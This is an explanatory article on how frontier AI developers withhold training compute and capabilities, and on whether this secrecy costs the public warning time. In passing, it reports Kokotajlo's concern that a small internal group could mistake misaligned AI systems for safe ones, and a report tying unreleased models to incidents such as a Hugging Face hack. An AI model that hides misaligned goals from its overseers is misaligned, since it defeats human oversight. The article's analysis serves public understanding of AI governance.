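# Secrecy about frontier AI training and the loss of public warning time

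## What developers keep secret and how warning time is measured

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time it is built. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the early 2020s, developers of large language models often published a model's size and the amount of computing used to train it. The leading companies have mostly stopped doing so, and they often use a model for weeks or months before announcing it. Critics think this leaves governments and the public less time to prepare. Defenders think secrecy prevents hype and racing, or that a small group should be told first. Both sides use "secrecy" and "warning" to mean several different things.

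### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A language model trains on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each round the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output.

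The sum is short enough to do by hand, and OpenAI's researchers did it in public for GPT-3, in an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Each parameter costs about 2 operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and working out the corrections brings the total to 6. GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so:

6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

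(This leaves out one component, the attention operation, which typically adds less than 10%.)

Anyone who knows the parameter count and the token count can therefore calculate the training compute, at least for a model built like GPT-3. A company that wants to hide the size of its training run has to hide at least one of those two numbers. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that outsiders can roughly estimate compute from the amount of data alone, though not the compute used by the whole project, since developers train many versions and may release only the last. Outsiders want the figure mainly because bigger runs have tended to produce more capable models, though how well size predicts capability is a separate and harder question.

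### Four things a developer can withhold

A developer can keep secret the size of a training run and the method used (the architecture, data and training techniques). It can also conceal that a finished model exists, or withhold measurements of the model's abilities, such as scores on exams, coding tests or hacking exercises.

A company can hide one of these without hiding the others. For example, it can report what a model did long before anyone outside can use it. Hiding a model's existence seems to be an exception, since a company that won't admit to having a model can hardly publish a full set of its scores.

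In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The public learned of this ability before it had access to the models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. 吕 (2026) reported in *OpenAI与Anthropic就密码学领域最新进展发表联合声明*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that they are also withholding the dates of the discoveries.

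### How disclosure declined

It was not unusual at the time for training figures like GPT-3's to be public. In 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* could still include a table of parameters, tokens and training FLOP for GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. Training the largest version of PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly eight times as much as GPT-3.

The best-known break with openness came in March 2023, when OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications" of large models, but did not say how much weight each carried. The weighting matters because a company could cite competition even for a harmless model. OpenAI also said it planned to give further technical details to additional third parties, who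 could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

The same report gave extensive detail about GPT-4's abilities. OpenAI published results for dozens of exams and benchmarks, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, around the bottom 10%. The report also included a graph of how the model's prediction error fell as compute rose. Its horizontal axis was scaled so that GPT-4's own compute equalled 1, which let readers see the shape of the curve but not how many operations GPT-4's training had used.

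Documentation has since become more scattered. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) traces the change from one long research paper for GPT-3, to the GPT-4 report, to a mix of launch posts, model pages and system cards (a developer's own safety and test summaries) for the GPT-5 series.

The main attempt to measure the trend across companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from Stanford and other American universities has published since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources that went into the model, 30 the model itself and its release, and 36 its use afterwards. Two team members scored each item independently, agreeing 89.4% of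 the time, and each company could then dispute its scores. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the team gathered public information on the other six, including Anthropic.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. The last two scores aren't directly comparable because both the test and the set of companies changed. Wan and colleagues rewrote the test for 2025, so that 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only 9 stayed the same, and several were deliberately stricter. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by some of the team, reports the fall "with this change in criteria in mind". The team also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and all four did badly. Without them, the other nine companies average about 49.

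So the 17-point fall probably overstates how much companies changed their behaviour. Cases in which a particular company stopped disclosing information are clearer evidence of change. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP, but Wan and colleagues note that it gave no such figure in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model of that year.

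The result on training compute doesn't depend on comparing years. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute their final training run used. IBM put the whole cost of its model at about $10 million and Writer at $7–8 million. Both are small projects by frontier standards. OpenAI and Anthropic earned none of the nine points for compute. Wan and colleagues add that developers were most opaque about the models that, by estimates from the research group Epoch AI, probably used the most compute. Yet 12 of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models could do. The team's explanation is that good scores help sell a product, while companies may see their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage to protect.

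No 2026 edition of the Index had appeared by early December 2026. The project's page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still leads with the December 2025 results, and *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a paper from November, cites nothing newer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a separate annual survey, describes the most capable systems as the least transparent and estimates that the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

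Developers of downloadable models are not much more open on this point. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the Index's indicators to 41 releases of open models. Only two releases met the requirement on final training compute. For some of the others, the developer gave hours of chip time or a compute budget, but not enough detail to earn the point. From one model to the next in the same family, disclosure fell in 11 cases, rose in 6 and stayed level in 7.

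### The hidden period and notice

Two lengths of time matter for warning. The hidden period runs from when a developer first has a capability to when the public is told about it. Notice runs from when affected people learn of a capability to when it can affect them.

| Event | Date | Who can use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training ends | 1 January | The developer |
| Internal use begins | 15 January | The developer's staff |
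| Announcement | 1 April | The developer's staff |
| Limited access | 15 April | Selected testers and customers |
| General release | 1 June | Any customer |
| Open-weight equivalent | 1 October | Anyone with suitable hardware |

Real releases skip or merge some of these steps, and companies do not always explain the order. In the 2025 Index, seven of the 13 companies disclosed their release stages. Google said a release may go from internal testing to trusted outside testers to a small share of users.

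The last row is the date when someone publishes a model of similar ability that anyone can download and run. The delay until then is the open-weight lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, and cites a figure of four months from Epoch AI. These are averages for general ability, and the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be quite different.

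In the invented case, the hidden period is three months, from 1 January to 1 April. The length of notice depends on how the capability reaches people. Someone whose job is at risk once any employer can buy the model gets two months' notice, from 1 April to 1 June. A company worried about criminals running a copy without the developer's safeguards gets six months. If the developer's own use of the model in January causes an accident outside the company, the victims get no notice.

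The hidden period and notice together make up the time between the developer having the capability and its effects arriving. If the release date is fixed, every extra month of hiding leaves a month less of notice. If the release date can move, a more secretive company can give more warning than a less secretive one. For example, a company that hides a model for six months, announces it, and starts selling it three months later gives three months' notice, while a company that announces and sells a model on the day it finishes training gives none.

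Outsiders usually struggle to tell when a hidden period began. A partly trained model may already have the ability, or the developer may discover it only months after training ends. Much of the wait can also be ordinary work on the model. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) mentions six months of alignment (training it to behave as intended) for GPT-4. The public knows only that the cryptographic weaknesses were discovered "in recent months". Anthropic and OpenAI say they promptly told the US government, which referred to the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December 2026, three days before the companies' joint statement. The government thus had private notice, meaning advance information that goes to governments, testers or defenders but not to the public. Without the dates of discovery, outsiders cannot calculate how much notice it had.

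### Months ahead of trend

People can also lose time because a model is better than they had reason to expect. Suppose researchers plot test scores against dates and fit a straight line to the earlier models:

expected score = a + b·t

Here t is the date in months, a is the expected score at month zero, and b is the number of points that the trend gains each month. If a new model scores s at date t, it sits s − a − b·t points above the line. Points on a test mean little to someone making plans, so the usual step is to divide by the slope:

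months ahead of trend = (s − a − b·t) / b

The result is the extra time the earlier trend would have needed to reach the same score. For example, if the trend on a hypothetical test starts at 100 and rises by 2 points a month, it reaches 120 at month 10. A model that scores 134 that month is 14 points above the trend and 14 / 2 = 7 months ahead of it, because the trend would not reach 134 until month 17. A slope of 2 is plausible, since Mozilla reports that open models trail closed ones on Epoch AI's capability index by an average of 8 points, or about four months.

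The estimate depends heavily on the slope of the trend line, and so on which earlier models the researchers include. If the line rose by 3.5 points a month, the same 14-point lead would put the model only 4 months ahead. A capability jump is a gain well above what the previous trend predicted for that date, so 14 points is not much of a jump if ordinary models often score 12 points above or below the line.

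The formula doesn't measure secrecy. If a developer announces a model seven months ahead of the trend on the day training ends, and publishes every score, people who planned around the trend still have seven months less than they thought. Another developer might privately use a model that is exactly on trend for half a year. Outsiders wouldn't know the model exists, but anyone who had followed the trend would have expected something about that good.

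Secrecy can still distort the measurement, because outsiders rely on the dates when developers announce their models. If every developer hides every model for three months, the whole trend line shifts by three months and the measured leads don't change. But a model that stays hidden for longer than usual will seem less far ahead than it was. Suppose the model that was seven months ahead stays hidden for eight months instead of the normal three. The trend rises another 10 points during the extra five months, so the lead that outsiders measure shrinks from 14 points to 4, or two months, which they would probably attribute to scatter.

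## The case that secrecy costs society time to prepare

Critics of secrecy usually argue that a longer hidden period leads to a bigger shock at the end of it. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. New abilities appear inside AI companies first, and the companies can use them to build the next model.
2. Outsiders cannot see those abilities until a company shows them.
3. Voters and officials change their minds about AI mostly when they can see or try a system.
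4. A later release therefore brings a larger shock and leaves people less time to respond.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step of the argument. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment, a company's own use of a model, as "upstream" of public release because it helps determine which products appear later and when. It also finds a circular problem in the second step, since regulators need information before they can oversee internal systems, but only oversight could force companies to provide it.

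Step 4 requires more than delay, because delaying every model equally only shifts the whole trend later. Releases become more abrupt if companies skip some models, if the delay grows, or if progress speeds up while the delay stays the same. The published versions of the argument mostly depend on at least one of these.

### OpenAI's argument for gradual release

OpenAI itself presented much of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman. The essay describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI "generally smarter than humans". Altman wanted to release a series of increasingly powerful systems because he thought a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one, giving people and institutions time to understand the systems, adapt the economy and pass regulation while the stakes were fairly low. He also wanted major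 governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale.

However, OpenAI said in the essay that it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for example because releases helped malicious actors or sped up an unsafe race.

OpenAI already had GPT-4 when Altman published this. The model was available inside the company for six months before its release in March 2023, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research. So the company was releasing its products in stages without telling the public what it had in the meantime.

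Altman made the case again in March 2024. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he said that "AI and surprise don't go together", and that OpenAI chose to talk about GPT-1, 2, 3 and 4 rather than build in secret until GPT-5. Fridman replied that, from the outside, progress looked like a series of leaps. Altman said it felt "pretty continuous" to him, but he accepted the point. He said OpenAI aimed to avoid "shock updates to the world", but he thought it was "somehow missing the mark".

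Both impressions could be accurate, because progress looks gradual to someone who follows every experiment and sudden to someone who sees one big model a year. About a minute earlier, Altman had declined to discuss Q*, a rumoured OpenAI project, saying only that the company was interested in better reasoning and hadn't "cracked the code yet". OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, that September.

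OpenAI later moved further toward the gradual view. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company came to see its 2019 decision to hold back the full version of GPT-2 as "outsized caution", which it blamed on having expected AGI to arrive in a single sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagreed, arguing that the staged release of GPT-2 already followed the gradual approach.

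### Progress that happens during training

Gradual release works best if a company's abilities don't grow much between one release and the next. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) describes how they might grow a lot through greater use of inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model. A model often does better on a problem when it uses more inference compute to reason for longer. A company can sell this extra reasoning to customers or use it during training to make a better model.

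If companies use most of their additional inference compute to serve customers, Ord thinks society may get some extra time to prepare. The first human-level systems might cost more to run than human workers, so researchers could study them and demonstrate them to world leaders before the systems had transformed much.

Companies may be able to use inference compute to train models in a loop. They would give a model a lot of this compute so that it produces better answers than usual, train a new model to give answers of that quality directly, and then repeat the process with the new model.

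Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It began with a network that had no training in the game. The program played much better when a search procedure used the network thousands of times to look ahead. After 25,000 games of self-play, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search produced, then repeated the process. Within 36 hours the program was better than the earlier version that had taken months to train and had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it had an estimated rating of 5,185, while the best humans were in the low 3,000s. Without any search, the final network was rated 3,055, roughly the level of a professional.

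Ord is unsure whether the loop would work for language models. It might stall early, take years of engineering, or work only in fields such as mathematics and coding. But if it did work, a company could make its best model much more capable without outsiders knowing. Ord expects this kind of training to exceed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but he reads the Act as requiring oversight only once the company deploys the model.

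The public and policymakers couldn't try these models, so the models wouldn't shift the Overton window, the range of policies that people are willing to consider. Ord expects this to lead to less regulation, and then to a more abrupt shock when the company deploys the models. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether AGI was getting closer, so they wouldn't know whether they needed emergency measures.

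Ord therefore wants companies to disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans for greater ones. Publishing training compute wouldn't be enough, because extra inference can make up for a smaller training run. As a rule of thumb, Ord counts each tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. Take a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and give it 10,000 times the usual inference:

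24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

It would perform like a model trained with about 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP, more than 60 times the EU threshold. (Ord notes that many methods stop improving well before that much inference.)

The claim about the Overton window is the least supported part of the argument. Ord states it without evidence, and it concerns politics rather than computing. Officials can also react to test scores, leaks or expert warnings about a system they have never used.

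### Hidden jumps from automated research

Stix and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at companies that use AI to do AI research. They say that progress over the past decade was publicly visible and fairly predictable, which gave governments some basis for planning. Automated research could make progress both faster and harder to see. Outsiders can notice improvements in released models by using them, but they can't use the models a company keeps internal.

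Their worked example uses algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. They assume that efficiency normally triples each year, so that after t years it is E₀ × 3ᵗ, where E₀ is the starting level. They then imagine a company whose internal AI raises the yearly gain from 3 times to 9 times. To find how long the company needs for a normal year's progress, they solve:

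9ᵗ = 3, so t = 0.5

The company makes a year's worth of progress in six months, which is double the normal speed. Its yearly gain is 9 times instead of 3, equal to two normal years of progress (3 × 3). Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but at triple the speed, the yearly gain would be 27 times and a normal year's progress would take four months.

They also expect a distinct jump each time the company puts a better system to work on its own research. This case is hypothetical, and they say full automation of AI research was not yet feasible when they wrote. Their evidence that companies hide models for long periods is also limited, because companies publish little about internal use. Apart from GPT-4, they cite Voice Engine, a speech model that OpenAI finished in late 2022 and did not make public until early 2024, and an Anthropic employee's remark that the company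 had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022. Companies or their staff chose to talk about these cases, so they don't show what is typical.

### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects companies to hide their models for longer as they approach AGI. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025), he guessed that frontier capabilities typically stay hidden for about three to nine months. He gives no data, though GPT-4 was hidden for six months, the middle of that range.

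Kokotajlo thinks company leaders would extend this period because they'd fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder, and being shut down. Secrets would also be easier to keep, since AI could do work that would otherwise require more people. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly for fear of losing its funding. He still expects the company to tell the White House, if only because a president who is already involved would be more likely to side with the company against a whistleblower.

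Some researchers also expect secrecy. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half of them expected companies to keep the models internal, and 20% expected public release. Participants also named pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about capabilities.

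Kokotajlo is more concerned about how few people would be checking the work than about how long the public has to adapt. A few dozen employees would have to judge whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. He predicts that they would most likely mistake misaligned systems, meaning ones that don't have the goals their makers intended, for safe ones. If the systems were aligned, that small group could have unprecedented power over everyone else.

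He used to think openness was bad because it would cause an intense race, which someone might win by cutting corners on safety. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening even if the American public doesn't. Soviet spies learned about the Manhattan Project while Congress still didn't know about it. He also says that he didn't take concentration of power seriously enough, and that he thought too simply about openness, since a company can tell people what its systems can do without letting anyone download them.

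His proposals start with chief executives promising not to train AGI in secret. He wants voluntary commitments and regulation to back this up:

- Once a model reaches a certain score, the company publishes its best internal results on all the capability measures of interest.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers get monitored access to every model that the company still uses internally.
- The company publishes a safety case, which explains why it doesn't think it is endangering the public, and lets employees criticise it without prior vetting.

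Kokotajlo estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into studying the models and the safety cases. He accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but expects company leaders and officials to exaggerate that drawback. He is less confident in these policies than in his account of the problem.

### Unreleased models in late 2026

In November 2026, Mills reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (2026), an article for the news site Axios, that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies, and wrote that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The article doesn't name its sources or measure the gap between the models, so the gap can't be expressed in months. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements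 that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

This fits the first two steps of the argument, but the reported motive differs from the ones Kokotajlo predicted. According to the sources, the companies were struggling to make the models safe enough to release, and some people wanted to keep future frontier models internal permanently. Altman's 2023 essay had allowed for such a change of plan.

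A model that is never released causes no release-day shock, but it can still affect people through discoveries, products built with its help, or accidents. Mills attributes some of the industry's worst safety incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Companies have also revealed unreleased models by publishing mathematics. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems. OpenAI also quotes the mathematician Noga Alon calling another internal model's solution to one of Paul Erdős's favourite problems "an outstanding achievement". In August, the company announced that an internal version of Astra, its next major model, had solved ten long-standing open problems. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing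 Math Problems* (2026) reported that Astra was not yet on sale. In November, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

Mills describes such results as a public display of the unreleased models' power. In one way they are better evidence than a benchmark score, because outsiders can check a proof without access to the model. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two organisations working on Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, confirmed the result the day after its release.

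A published result gives advance notice to some people but not others. A software company learns that a very capable model exists before competitors or criminals outside the developer can use it. Mathematicians working on the problem the result addresses get no notice, because the announcement itself affects them. Landymore mentions one who had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for over a decade and had to publish early because of Anthropic's announcement.

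Outsiders also can't learn from a proof how good the model is at hacking, how much it costs to run, or how long the company has had it. Companies can choose their most impressive results, too. First Proof made failures easier to count, because outside experts set the problems and OpenAI ran the model on all ten. Few people can learn much from the Riemann proof, which runs to about 60,000 pages with no readable paper to explain it. If people mostly respond to systems they can see or try, results like this will probably change experts' minds long before they affect public opinion.

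So outsiders in 2026 knew that strong unreleased models existed, but not how far ahead those models were in most other skills. In April, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) described "a continued lack of visibility" for policymakers and the public.

### Whether disclosure speeds up rivals

Some readers of Kokotajlo's post *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* defended the view he had abandoned. One commenter doubted that American AI companies spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. If they don't, rivals could learn a lot from the disclosures he proposed. Internal results could point them toward promising research and help them raise money. Access to a model could let them distil it, which means training a cheaper model on its outputs. OpenAI was worried enough about speeding up competitors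 that it consulted forecasters before launching GPT-4.

Another commenter replied that this explains why a company wouldn't want to disclose alone, but that a rule for every company should be judged by its overall effects. A closer race would make things worse only if companies spend more on safety when their rivals are further behind. The commenter also thought that investors and people in the industry basically know what is going on already, while the wider public lacks more credible sources and can dismiss it as hype. The first commenter was sympathetic, but saw a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would hurt safety spending on balance.

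They didn't settle how large the speed-up would be, which the first commenter had suggested might be the crux. Its size presumably depends on what a company discloses. Rivals can learn from a test score that something is possible, which may attract investment, but not how to do it. Giving 10,000 researchers access creates a real risk that someone will distil the model, even with monitoring. The objection is therefore much stronger against that proposal than against Ord's request for companies to disclose what their models can do. Secrecy may also be a poor defence against foreign governments, which can try to steal internal models, as AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out.

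### Whether gradual progress makes secrecy harmless

Another reader of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* asked how secret these models would be. The reader argued that progress is almost predictable and that everyone knows the next improvements will be longer tasks, better memory and fewer hallucinations. If told that a company was three to nine months ahead, the reader would guess that it was ahead in those areas.

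This objection is good while progress is steady and hidden models stay on trend, although a particular dangerous skill could still come as a surprise. It weakens if progress speeds up inside companies, as the table shows. The table applies the two rates from Stix and colleagues' example to Kokotajlo's range of hidden periods.

| Hidden period | Efficiency gain at 3× a year | Efficiency gain at 9× a year | Equivalent time at the old pace |
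|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3× | 1.7× | 6 months |
| 6 months | 1.7× | 3× | 12 months |
| 9 months | 2.3× | 5.2× | 18 months |

At the faster rate, a company that hides its models for the same length of time as before hides twice as much progress, measured in months of the old trend. These figures are for efficiency, which doesn't translate directly into what a model can do.

Insiders' impressions may also have changed. In 2024 Altman thought progress felt continuous from inside OpenAI, but Mills reports that recent breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic have shocked researchers. If people with access to the models were surprised, outsiders probably couldn't have predicted the breakthroughs much better by extrapolating from public models. A speed-up confined to unreleased models wouldn't appear in outsiders' trend lines until a company released one of them or reported what it could do.

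## The case that silence prevents hype and premature alarm

Defenders of silence argue that announcing a model can push rivals to build faster, mislead people because the developer doesn't yet know what the model can do, and alarm people into bad decisions or teach them to ignore the next warning. Writers often treat these claims as one, but they need different evidence and support different policies. For example, a company worried about misleading people could finish its tests before announcing a model, but if it were worried about racing, it would still have a reason to hide a model it fully understood.

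### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the typical claim about racing: when one company announces a breakthrough, others feel pressure to release something quickly and often cut short their planned safety evaluations.

Before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI tried to estimate how the launch would affect "acceleration risk". The *GPT-4 System Card* defines this as the danger that racing leads to lower safety standards, the spread of bad norms and faster AI timelines. OpenAI recruited expert forecasters, chosen for their records in forecasting competitions. They predicted how changes to the launch, including changes to its timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold access, would affect "concrete indicators" of acceleration risk.

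The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration. The two that OpenAI named were waiting a further six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI didn't report what the forecasters predicted about commercial terms. It also didn't publish the number of forecasters, the indicators, the probabilities or the size of any effect, so readers can't tell whether the extra six months would have slowed rivals by a week or by half a year.

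These were also only forecasts. Nobody could check the one about further delay, because OpenAI launched without it and didn't explain why. OpenAI did give a reason to doubt the forecast about publicity. It had learned from recent launches that quiet communication may not help much when a model has new abilities that people can easily try. It didn't name those launches, but the obvious candidate is ChatGPT, which it had released less than four months earlier as a low-key research preview. If quiet communication doesn't help much, holding a model back would do more to slow rivals than releasing it without fanfare.

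Versions of the GPT-4 system card differ on how long OpenAI spent on safety work before the launch. The version on OpenAI's website gives six months, but readers discussing the passage online quoted a text that gave eight. The six-month version has an extra footnote saying that some of the safety work started earlier, which may account for the difference. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release, so another six months of silence would have extended the hidden period to about 13 months.

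### Anthropic's delay of Claude

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. The company began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic also said that it generally doesn't publish its research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress.

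Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since explained the decision several times. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he put the delay at about six months. He said Anthropic was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to be the company to "kick off a race". In February 2026, NDTV quoted him as saying that "probably the world gained a few months". He also called the delay "very commercially expensive" because it probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

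The usual reply is that ChatGPT started the race anyway. Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, dates Amodei's decision to the summer of 2022, about three months before ChatGPT came out. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". He compared it to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. One company's restraint works only until another releases a similar model.

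Anthropic's delay could have postponed the race by at most the time between when it could have released Claude and ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. That is about three months on Perrigo's dates, or about six if Claude was ready in May. Even that maximum assumes that a chatbot from a startup of roughly 50 people would have caused as much excitement as OpenAI's did.

However many months it was, the companies got most of the benefit. Amodei valued the months as time to build the systems safely. The public couldn't use them to prepare because it didn't know there was anything to prepare for. Perrigo also credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to risks that had worried Amodei for years, so delaying the race probably delayed government attention too.

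### Whether hiding progress slows a race

The racing claim assumes that companies take more risks when they can see a rival pulling ahead. Some experimental evidence supports this, but only weakly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

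The data supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses. Players took about as many risks when the setback could reach 90% as when it could reach 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so; by one estimate, the odds were about 1.8 times as high. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

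Players could always see what their opponent had just done, so the experiment can't show how they would behave without that information. A company that can't see what its rivals are doing might relax, or it might assume the worst and race harder.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied hidden progress with a mathematical model of two companies. Each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading company's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and falls at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Since α is larger than β, both earn more if they advance together.

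Suppose the companies start level with each other and with safety. They can both slow down to match the speed of safety (pacing) or both race forever. With r as the rate at which they discount future profits, and current profit set to 1, the two options are worth:

pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Here λ is the constant disaster risk that would be as costly as the actual risk, which can change over time. Pacing is worth more to both companies when:

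λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

For example, if racing together raises profits by 10% a year and safety advances at 40% of full speed, pacing is better for both when the risk of disaster is above 6% a year.

A company may still cheat if it can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag during which new capabilities stay hidden inside the company, earning no profit and posing no risk. Suppose one company secretly races while the other advances only as fast as safety does. In their example, the racing company's lead grows by 0.6 months of full-speed progress for every month of the lag, so a three-month lag hides a lead of 1.8 months and a nine-month lag hides 5.4 months. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more attractive and mutual restraint harder to sustain.

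This is theory, and it matters most when companies are trying to slow down together. In 2022 Anthropic had no such arrangement with OpenAI, so keeping quiet about Claude didn't undermine one. In September 2026, Amodei publicly called for pacing frontier AI development, and Altman and other company leaders voiced support. Each company now has more reason to know what the others have, so silence is harder to defend as a way to prevent a race.

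Companies that are racing also have their own reasons for secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy and so make public debate about the risks harder. If that's right, the industry's secrecy may just be a sign that it is already racing.

### Early claims about uncertain abilities

An honest early claim can still be wrong. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that a developer doesn't truly know what a model can do until it is "deployed to a million people". Testing beforehand helps, but he said there was no way to be sure.

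Suppose a developer suspects that its models have 100 dangerous abilities, of which 20 are real. A quick test detects 18 of the real ones but also wrongly flags 24 of the other 80. If the developer announces all 42, only 43% of its warnings are correct. Three months later, a better test detects the same 18 and wrongly flags only 4, so 82% of the warnings are correct. Waiting nearly doubles the share of warnings that are correct, but the public loses three months' notice of 18 real dangers.

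The developer could instead publish the early results and explain that more than half are probably wrong, but that caveat may get lost as the news spreads. This is roughly what happened with GPT-2. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it released only a small version with 124 million parameters. It held back the full version, with 1.5 billion, because it was concerned that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. Many news stories turned this concern into a claim that the AI was too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

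OpenAI later considered its caution excessive, although Brundage defended the staged release. The lack of misuse may mean that GPT-2 was too weak to do much harm, or that the nine months helped people prepare. GPT-2 also fits the case for silence poorly, because OpenAI told everyone about the model and withheld only the model itself. Saying nothing would have prevented the headlines, but it would also have given outside researchers less reason to start working on detecting machine-written text.

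The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 misled people in the other direction. Altman had said he was "scared" of the model's abilities and, at the launch, called it a "PhD-level expert", according to Bloomberg Government's opinion article *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*. Before the launch, he posted an image of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from Star Wars, which got almost six million views, according to Marcus's *GPT-5*. Many users were disappointed with the model. The Week's *GPT-5* reports that OpenAI had to restore access to an older one.

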